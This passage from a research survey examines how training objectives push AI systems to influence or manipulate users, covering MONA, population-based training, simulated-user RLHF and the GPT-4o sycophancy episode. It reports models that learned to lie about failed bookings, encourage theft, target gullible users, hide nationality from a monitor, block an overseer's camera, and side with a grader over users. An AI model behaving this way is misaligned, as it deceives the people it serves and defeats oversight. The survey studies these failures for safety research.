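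It also allows any influence that raises the score within the step, as clickbait does, and does nothing to limit side effects that build up over time. Kanwal and Tran describe a recommender that optimizes immediate enjoyment and so serves more and more short, highly stimulating content. Over months, users' attention spans may shrink until they no longer enjoy anything long. The system doesn't choose any single recommendation to produce this result. The limits that Kanwal and Tran propose would still apply, because they cap the shift itself, whatever the system was optimizing.

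A system that appears myopic, planning only one step ahead, can in effect plan much further. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It made one choice at a time, but the watch time it predicted depended on everything it would recommend for the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system, collects new data and retrains the predictor, it carries out policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. Retraining measures how well the latest policy does in the long run, and choosing the video with the highest prediction improves on that policy.

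Suppose a session with Bob lasts three steps, and the system picks whichever action has the higher predicted total for the rest of the session. The company starts with a system that never influences Bob, except in occasional random trials that supply data on what happens when it does.

1. In the first round of data, exposing natural Bob at the start leads to −100 − 100 + 10 = −190, because the system then leaves influenced Bob alone, which he hates. Inaction leads to 30. But the data also show that exposure works better than inaction once he is influenced, so the retrained system keeps influenced Bob influenced.
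2. In the second round, a random exposure at the start leads to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because the new system follows it up. That beats 30, so after the next retraining the system exposes natural Bob at the start of every session.

After two rounds, a system that only compares predictions for its next action follows the same policy as a three-step planner. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender may be the longest horizon among the metrics it optimizes. They add that accurate predictions are hard to obtain, that users and content keep changing, and that real systems also filter and reorder their recommendations. These factors could weaken the effect, but nobody had measured by how much.

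### Short-sighted learners that act for the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an earlier warning about myopia in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behavior changes the data it later receives, as when a recommender changes its users. They call an incentive hidden if an algorithm behaves as though it weren't there, and they wanted to know what causes algorithms to start acting on such incentives.

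Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the present step by ½ and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that cares only about the present step should defect every time and earn −½ per step, even though steady cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation in this game represents giving up present reward to bring about a future change, so it is a sign of failure in such a learner.

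Ordinary one-step learners passed the test by almost always defecting. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, large populations often ended up cooperating. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate performed better over time, so the selection process copied them.

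The failure can occur without selection. Q-learning with the weight on future rewards set to zero still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so its current reward tends to include the benefit of its previous move, which it counts toward the value of the current one.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the effect of articles on interests. The researchers had built that effect into the simulation, so the experiment shows only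 that selection among learners can amplify the resulting change.

The remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A company that trains several one-step recommenders and keeps the one with the best quarterly figures runs a similar selection process, so its engineers can't rely on one-step training alone.

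### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

One-step training has an obvious cost, because many useful tasks require actions that pay off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, try to keep the protection without losing the foresight. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step i, the system maximizes

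$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system can learn to take a first step towards a distant goal, but only if the overseer can see why that step is useful. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagram test to show which incentives MONA removes. In ordinary training, paths run from an action through every later state to every later reward, whereas under MONA they stop at the present step's reward and approval. The system therefore has no incentive to prepare a later exploit, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

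Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In each setting, the two methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

- In a programming task, a language model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
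- In a loan task, a model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey it through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality.
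- In a grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

The grid experiments also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval. With noise added to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, a range of horizons was long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a 2026 follow-up, reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary training in this grid and added approval functions that the system learns from data.

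The rule against using outcomes proved essential. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a frozen copy of a model finish the job. The first model was still trained one step at a time, but it learned to convey nationality to the frozen one, and the exploit returned. Something similar happens when a recommender optimizes session watch time one video at a time, because an action's consequences also affect its immediate score.

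MONA is likely to reduce performance somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a surprising and brilliant move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which an overseer would probably not have approved in advance. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they thought developers could still catch and fix. MONA also doesn't help with exploits that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

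The experiments show that far-sighted approval can replace long-horizon optimization when the overseer knows the intended task. When the system can change people, the overseer's preferences play the role that R<sub>θ</sub> played before. If natural Bob gives the approval, the system leaves him alone, and the score never includes his later enthusiasm for conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob would instead approve each exposure to those theories as good for his future, so the system would keep him influenced.

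## Scoring everything by final preferences, and what training on human ratings rewards

MONA's overseer has to judge each action before seeing its consequences. The final-preference objective puts the judgment at the other end. It takes the reward function the person has once the interaction is over, $R_{\theta_H}$, and uses it to score every step, including steps the person lived through with different preferences:

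$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_H}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \,\big]$$

Here θ<sub>H</sub> is the person's cognitive state after the system's last action, so even that action can change the score of everything before it.

The argument for this objective is that people often judge better afterwards. A graduate can say more about whether a degree was worth the trouble than an applicant can, or a student on the night before an exam. Carroll and colleagues describe the intuition that people generally refine their wants and evaluations over time. People also make mistakes in hindsight, as Kahneman's subjects arguably did when they chose to repeat the longer round of cold water. The bigger problem is that the system can use the whole interaction to influence the person who will look back on it.

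### Picking the judge

Bob's case shows the problem in a single step. He starts in the natural state, and the system either leaves him alone or exposes him to conspiracy theories.

| | Do nothing | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob after the step | Natural | Influenced |
| Score from Bob as he was before the step | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob as he is after the step | 10 | 100 |

The final-preference objective uses only the bottom row, where influencing Bob scores 100 and not influencing him scores 10. It leaves out the −100 in the row above, which the moment-by-moment objective would count. The best policy would be the same even if natural Bob scored the exposure at minus a million. Carroll and colleagues call the objective a "carte blanche" for influence.

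When the system plans several steps, its last action determines which Bob judges all of them. Over ten steps, it can earn at most 100 if it ends with natural Bob, by never exposing him, but it can earn 1,000 if it ends with influenced Bob, by exposing him every time. The system chooses the plan with the higher total, so it influences Bob.

The comparison again puts both Bobs' scores on one scale. If we divided influenced Bob's scores by 20, he would give 5 to exposure and −5 to inaction. His preferences would be the same, but the system would leave him alone because 5 is less than 10.

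The objective also rewards the kitchen robot for blocking the plates until a cook who likes plates starts carrying onions. After five onions, the cook's preference for onion work has risen to 31/32. The final-preference objective scores the first onion at that level too, so the robot gets credit for enjoyment the cook didn't have at the time.

### Releasing Derek at the last step

The objective has a stranger effect on Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate being one. In Carroll and colleagues' model, his ambition comes back when the assistant stops encouraging him. The best policy is to push him into poetry, keep him there until one step before the end, and then let go. Using the same scores as before, with 0 for any step at which the assistant leaves him alone, ten steps give these totals:

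| Plan | Derek at the end | Total by his final preferences | Total of the scores he gives at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave him alone | Ambitious | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him at every step | Unhappy | −100 | −80 |
| Encourage him for nine steps, then stop | Ambitious | 90 | −70 |

If the assistant never stopped, unhappy Derek would judge the outcome, and he would condemn all ten steps. Because it stops just in time, the final judge is a Derek who again wants to be a poet, and he approves of the nine steps he spent as one, even though he was miserable for eight of them.

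A system that makes a new plan at every step doesn't even release him. Each plan ends with a release, but the system carries out only the first action, which is to encourage him, and then plans again. In Carroll and colleagues' list of best policies, such a system encourages Derek forever if it looks at least two steps ahead. If it looks only one step ahead, it leaves him alone, because encouraging him once would mean scoring the plan by unhappy Derek's preferences.

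### Where hindsight works

The same objective handles clickbait better than most of the others. In the earlier example, the best three-step plan under the moment-by-moment objective was news, news, clickbait. Under the final-preference objective, the clickbait at the end of that plan leaves the reader disillusioned, and the disillusioned reader scores the three steps at 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Three steps of news score 9. The best policy is to serve news at every step, whatever the horizon.

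The objective also protects the man who drinks less water than he aims to, because scaring him about dehydration would make him look back on his days less favorably.

In both of these cases, the person who was influenced ends up thinking worse of what happened, but Bob ends up thinking better of it. The formula treats his approval the same way as the reader's disapproval. So hindsight works as a check only when the influence doesn't also improve the person's opinion of it.

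Philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that this test can mislead if the nudge manipulated the person's preferences. He proposed requiring that the person judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Bob's exposure would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's.

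### Finding the objective inside a training method

Hardly any developer writes down $R_{\theta_H}$ and maximizes it. To find out which objective a training method comes closest to, a designer can ask three things about the feedback it uses:

1. Who gives the feedback? It may be the user or a paid rater who never uses the product. The system gains by influencing whoever that is.
2. When do they give it? They may give it before the interaction, during it or afterwards.
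3. How much of the interaction does each judgment cover, and over how many steps does the training add up the scores?

Carroll and colleagues work through this by imagining someone who scores one step of an interaction, and asking which cognitive state the score came from. They consider three cases, and say there are others:

- The score comes from the person's state at that step. Adding up such scores gives the moment-by-moment objective.
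- The score comes from a single state that depends on the interaction. If it is the state at the end, the result is the final-preference objective, and if it is the state at the start, the result is the initial-preference objective.
- The score comes from one fixed state, whatever happens in the interaction. This is the privileged objective.

Here is how the questions sort some common or plausible methods:

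| Training method | Who judges, and when | What each judgment covers | Closest objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommender trained on total clicks | The user, at each step | That step | Moment by moment |
| Chatbot trained on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each reply, added up over conversations | The user, after each reply | That reply | Moment by moment |
| Chatbot trained on one rating per conversation | The user, at the end | The whole conversation | Final preferences |
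| Chatbot trained on an interview about what the user wants, then on long simulated conversations | The user, before the start | Everything that follows | Initial preferences |
| Agent trained on people's comparisons of video clips, with each clip as long as the task | A rater, after each clip | The whole clip | Final preferences |

The two middle chatbots could have the same users, buttons and underlying model. Moving the button from each reply to the end of the conversation means the system has to satisfy the preferences the user has at the end, rather than those the user has at each reply.

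These matches are informal. They depend on most of the conditions listed earlier for reward modeling, such as the system being able to infer the cognitive state of whoever gives the feedback. Carroll and colleagues think that real projects, which break these conditions, probably do worse than the matches suggest. They cite a 2023 proof by Siththaranjan and others that, under weaker assumptions, training on comparisons from many users amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each alternative it beats. A Borda count is more orderly than one might expect, but nobody chose it as a fair way to settle disputes between natural and influenced Bob.

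### Training on ratings, word by word or reply by reply

Developers usually train chatbots on human judgments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters read two or more replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer builds a reward model from their choices and uses it to train the chatbot. For RLHF, the answers to the three questions are "a paid rater", "after reading" and "one reply". Both of the earlier readings are still possible, because RLHF resembles the final-preference objective if a step is one word (strictly, one token) and the myopic objective if a step is one reply.

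On the word-by-word reading, training rewards the chatbot for anything in a reply that makes the rater favor that reply by the end. Carroll and colleagues give flattery, an air of authority and hidden information as examples. They concede that this reading stretches the idea of changing preferences, since it treats each word as a chance to change what the rater wants. It also assumes that raters start each new reply in the same state.

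On the reply-by-reply reading, the chatbot can still infer things about the user from the current message and shape its answer to win approval. One example of such influence, according to Carroll and colleagues, is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

Even when each step is a single reply, it matters whether the score reflects the rater's preferences before or after reading it. The myopic objective defined earlier uses the preferences from before. Bob would rate an exposure −100 beforehand and 100 afterwards. Raters have to read a reply before they can rate it, so in practice their ratings reflect their preferences afterwards. If one reply could change a reader as thoroughly as one exposure changes Bob, training on single replies would reward that change. Short steps protect against this because most replies can't change a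 reader that much.

A chatbot also has less information about paid raters than about users, whose messages reveal a lot about them. The text a rater judges usually contains nothing about the rater, so the chatbot can learn only what works on raters on average. This is one reason to expect more trouble when developers train on feedback from users, which is free to collect.

### Language models trained on simulated users

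In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Conversations ran for one or two replies. After each round, the researchers trained the Llama model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

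There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and rated the model highly if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them. It told one pharmacist with a lottery habit that taking medication from work to sell was a clever plan.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of making it.
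- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed them too.

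Real users of a therapy chatbot would not all want encouragement to steal, so the researchers also trained models on mixed groups, in which some users rewarded harmful support and the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from background notes about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which may seem too obvious a hint. In a follow-up, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behavior faster. In another version, half the users were susceptible but all the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out during the conversation whether a user was susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible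 users and 20% of those with the others.

An objective that averages over users hides this kind of harm. At 2%, the system's average behavior looks fine, and so do most conversations an auditor might pick at random.

### Remedies that fell short

Mixing ordinary safety training into every round did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked. The harmful training had barely changed those scores, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they did not differ from the original model's.

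They also had another language model read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. This helped more, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to raise doubts about whether the user should book. The vetoing model let many of these conversations through, although it had been told that the user couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, the vetoing model removed most of the harmful examples, but the trained model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

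Asking the model for its reasons didn't help much either. When the researchers had one of the therapy models write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

None of these users came to want something new in the way that Bob does. The therapy users already wanted to drink or steal, and the model told them what they wanted to hear. The booking users wanted a ticket throughout and ended up with a false belief about whether they had one. Both cases can still count as influence in the formal model, because a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues call what they found feedback gaming and avoid the word "tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in what people value.

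The advice conversations come closest. The model's first reply can change the user in a way that raises the rating of its second, since a user who has gone gambling and enjoyed it rates more generously. This is the moment-by-moment incentive over two steps. However, the researchers built the enjoyment into the simulation, and they call that part unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was so unstable at that length that the result is little evidence of what a better method would learn.

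The study's obvious weakness is that its users are simulated. Williams and colleagues point to an experiment by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which RLHF taught language models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That experiment supports the finding about deception, though in a lower-stakes setting. It doesn't address lasting changes in what people want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

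A few months later, something similar happened with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

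The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. It also said that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

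Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to treating such behavior as a reason to block a release.

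The trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, from the same sort of people at the same point in the conversation. A model that has learned to please users in the moment will do well on a test of whether they are pleased in the moment. The expert testers, who were judging from a different position, were the ones who noticed something.

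In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it hadn't fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. In this report's terms, the thumbs signal was close to myopic, and a later judgment might have been less favorable. But moving the judgment later would help only if users came to see through the flattery, as readers do with clickbait. If the flattery made them want more of it, a later judgment would have been even more favorable.

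The episode is good evidence that real users' ratings can reward flattery, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the flattery changed anyone's preferences. The update was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI reported no measurements of what users wanted before and after.

### Models that side with their grader

These points concern what a training method rewards, which may differ from what the model learns to pursue. A model trained on ratings might learn to pursue what the ratings were supposed to measure, and behave well even when the ratings fail to measure it, or it might learn to pursue the ratings themselves. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from behavior alone, because they lead to the same actions whenever the grader wants what the developer wants.

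In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following its grader over its users.

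The documents had to describe both sides, because in early trials that described only one authority, models guessed that the others would want the same thing. A model trying to please users would therefore also follow the grader. The researchers checked the final method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority, and it identified the right one.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the researchers set authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed little over the run. So the training seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

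One test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the 9% rate is the striking result. The model could keep its promise, and mostly did once it believed that the grader would reward it for doing so.

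In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. A version trained to cheat on tests for reward shifted by an average of 86 points. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly coding. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model gets.

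The grader in these experiments is an automated process, so no person's preferences could have changed. The study is relevant to influence only by inference. If a model learns to pursue its grader's approval, and the grader is later a person whose approval it can affect, then the model has the same reason to influence that person that the final-preference objective gives a system to influence Bob. This inference is plausible, but nobody tested it in these three cases. To test it, researchers would have to ask people to evaluate the same behavior before and after they used the system, and then estimate how much their evaluations would have changed without it.

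## Using the person without the system as the comparison

A designer can also include in the objective an estimate of how someone would have changed if the system had done nothing, and use that version of the person as the standard. Some proposals score the system by the preferences that version would have, while others use the comparison to limit what the system may do.

### Scoring by the preferences the person would have had

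Under the natural-shifts objective, the system maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}\mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

At each step, the objective weights every cognitive state θ by the probability that the person would be in that state by then under the inaction policy. It uses these hypothetical states to score the dinners or conversations the person really has.

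The system can't influence the preferences used to score it, so it gains nothing by changing the person to prefer what it does. Those preferences can still develop over time, which the initial-preference objective doesn't allow. Charlie, the therapy user who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, might have started to question them after a month without the chatbot. If so, from that point on this objective scores the chatbot by the preferences of the Charlie who questions them.

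This comparison also mostly stops the system from keeping Bob believing in conspiracy theories. If he starts out influenced, the objective scores the first step by his influenced preferences, so the system exposes him to conspiracy theories once. Without the system, he would have been natural from the second step on, so the objective scores those steps by his natural preferences and the system leaves him alone.

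However, the weights don't depend on what has actually happened. Suppose a friend has a 60% chance of visiting Alice after the first evening and talking her out of her health worries. For the second evening, the assistant gives relaxed Alice a weight of 0.6 and worried Alice 0.4. A burger is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, and a salad is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The assistant therefore orders the burger even if the friend never came and Alice is still worried, in which case she scores it at −4.

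Recalculating the weights at every step from the person's present state would fix this, but Bob would again stay influenced. Influenced Bob scores the first step of each new plan, so the system exposes him, which keeps him influenced when it makes the next one. Carroll and colleagues list this as the best policy for a system that replans.

### Why Derek still becomes a poet

Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. If the assistant left him alone, he would never write and never find out that he dislikes it, so he would stay ambitious. The objective therefore uses his ambitious preferences to score all ten steps. Encouragement earns 100 points and leaving him alone earns 0, as under the initial-preference objective, even though Derek is unhappy for nine of the ten steps if he is encouraged.

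The same thing happens with the reader who becomes disillusioned with clickbait. If ordinary news counts as inaction, the reader would have stayed trusting without the system. A trusting reader gives clickbait 5 and news 3, so three steps of clickbait score 15 and three steps of news score 9, although the real reader would give the clickbait only 5 + 0 + 0.

In both cases, the hypothetical scorer hasn't had the experience that changed the real person's mind. The two objectives are the same when the person would have stayed the same without the system, so using natural shifts helps only people who would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues add that using this objective means giving up on helping people improve more than they would have alone. If Charlie would never have questioned his thinking without the chatbot, the chatbot gets no credit for prompting him to.

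### Reward functions the agent can't influence

Researchers working on reward tampering arrived at a similar design. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can't affect which reward function it should expect to learn. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process.

In the first, the agent scores real outcomes with a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have been in force if it had followed some fixed policy π<sup>safe</sup>:

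$$\sum_t R_{\tilde{\theta}_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}_t$ is that hypothetical reward function at step t. If π<sup>safe</sup> is inaction and the reward function is a person's preferences, this objective is very close to the natural-shifts objective. It handles chance better, though, because it uses what would have happened under π<sup>safe</sup> in this particular history. If the friend didn't visit Alice, and wouldn't have visited without the assistant either, the worried version of Alice does the scoring.

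In the grid with rocks and diamonds, where the agent starts with the wrong reward function, Everitt and colleagues choose a π<sup>safe</sup> under which the agent walks to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward function, so it collects diamonds as intended. If the agent stood still under π<sup>safe</sup> instead, the user would never have made the correction, and the agent would collect rocks. The design works here because the researchers chose a comparison policy that leads to the right correction.

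Under the assumptions used for current-reward-function optimization (that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based), the agent's only possible instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Everitt and colleagues count it as a drawback that the agent may ignore a real update that users wouldn't have made under π<sup>safe</sup>. This drawback is serious for people; for example, the agent may ignore Derek's discovery that he hates writing poetry.

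The second way is direct learning. The agent assumes there is one intended reward function, which it can't observe, and treats everything the user does as evidence about that function. It can't tamper with the intended function, and under similar assumptions its only reason to influence the evidence is to make the evidence more informative. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy.

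Direct learning depends heavily on the designer's model of how the evidence relates to the intended function. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't use them to check that model. One common model assumes that users act roughly rationally in pursuing their goals, but this assumption doesn't cover how they act after the agent has manipulated them. In Alice's case, direct learning would also have to treat her earlier and later instructions as evidence about a single fixed set of preferences, which she may not have.

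Neither design limits how the agent gathers information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. As a safeguard, they suggest having the agent plan as if its learning process will never change, so it has no reason to resist changes to that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that returns the current reward function.

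### Leaving the person's mind out of the calculation

Scoring a system by hypothetical preferences still gives it a reason to change people's real preferences, because people act on the real ones. Without the assistant, the man who always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for would have gone on aiming for two. Carroll and colleagues therefore still list scaring him into aiming for three as the best policy under the natural-shifts objective, because he would then drink two.

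Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove this reason too. They divide the state into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A delicate state is one that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and a person's political beliefs might be an example. For each action a, the system maximizes

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar{a}},\,a}$$

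This is the total reward if the system takes action a and then follows policy π, while the delicate state Z develops as it would have after a default action ā. The calculation uses this hypothetical Z everywhere, including where Z affects what the person does. If the water drinker's target is delicate, the assistant calculates as though he will aim for two whatever it says to him, so it has nothing to gain by scaring him.

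Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set the hypothetical value of Z. A designer can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how such states usually develop, or freeze Z at its present value. They classify current-reward-function optimization as freezing, so that method also compares the person with a hypothetical person who never changes.

In one of their tests, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent that calculates as if the person will stay on the path takes the long way, but it takes the short path if the person is already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. In Bob's case, the system would never try to make him a conspiracy theorist,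 but it would serve him conspiracy theories if he became one by accident.

The method removes the system's reason to change people, but the system may still change them as a side effect. It is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to be bad. Derek's contentment isn't stable, because encouraging him to write makes him unhappy even though the assistant gains nothing from his unhappiness. A single bad case can prove that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since those preferences already withstand competing pressures. But they also imagine a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalizing, so an honest attempt to interest the user would radicalize them.

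The researchers tested the method in the news simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, where users grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because an accurate recommender keeps showing users the same topics, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. Users' loyalty grew about as much as before, as intended, because the researchers hadn't classed loyalty as delicate.

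### A recommender with a penalty for changing its users

Another 2022 simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used random recommendations as the baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted companies to predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. Their ideal baseline was how users' preferences would develop if they could see all the content there is and choose freely, but nobody can collect such data.

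The method has two stages. First, a neural network learns from records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose. The records don't include people's preferences, so the network estimates them at each step, and a formula that the researchers assume is known converts the estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the estimate if the prediction is poor. Second, the network simulates an unreleased recommender. It predicts a user's preferences, simulates a choice from what the new recommender would show, adds that choice to the history and repeats.

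Because the users were simulated, the researchers had a record of everyone's true preferences, which no company has. The users tended to adopt preferences that the recommendations made convenient. Users with certain preferences were more profitable to serve because they chose more predictably. After training on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, the network estimated preferences nearly as well as an exact calculation that used the rules governing the users' behavior.

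The researchers then trained recommenders to maximize the sum of three scores for each item a user chose. The scores were based on the user's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had by then under random recommendations. The researchers call this a penalty because an item loses points if it suits only the user's changed preferences.

| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
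| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped create and worst by the other two standards. It had moved most users into one narrow range of preferences. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to their initial ones and to those they would have had under random recommendations. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of almost 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would notice it.

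The penalized recommender was bound to do well on the total, since it was trained to maximize that total. A more informative test used the network in place of the true users, both to train the recommenders and to evaluate them. The network's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly, and its estimate for the penalized one was close to the true total (15.15 against 15.52). But it overestimated the total for the recommender without a penalty (7.17 against 3.36), which is a worrying direction of error in a method meant to catch manipulation.

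Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would shift its users' preferences, and they warn that real people are more complicated. The random recommendations used as the baseline also changed preferences in this simulation, so staying close to the baseline means staying close to another kind of influence.

### Forbidding any departure

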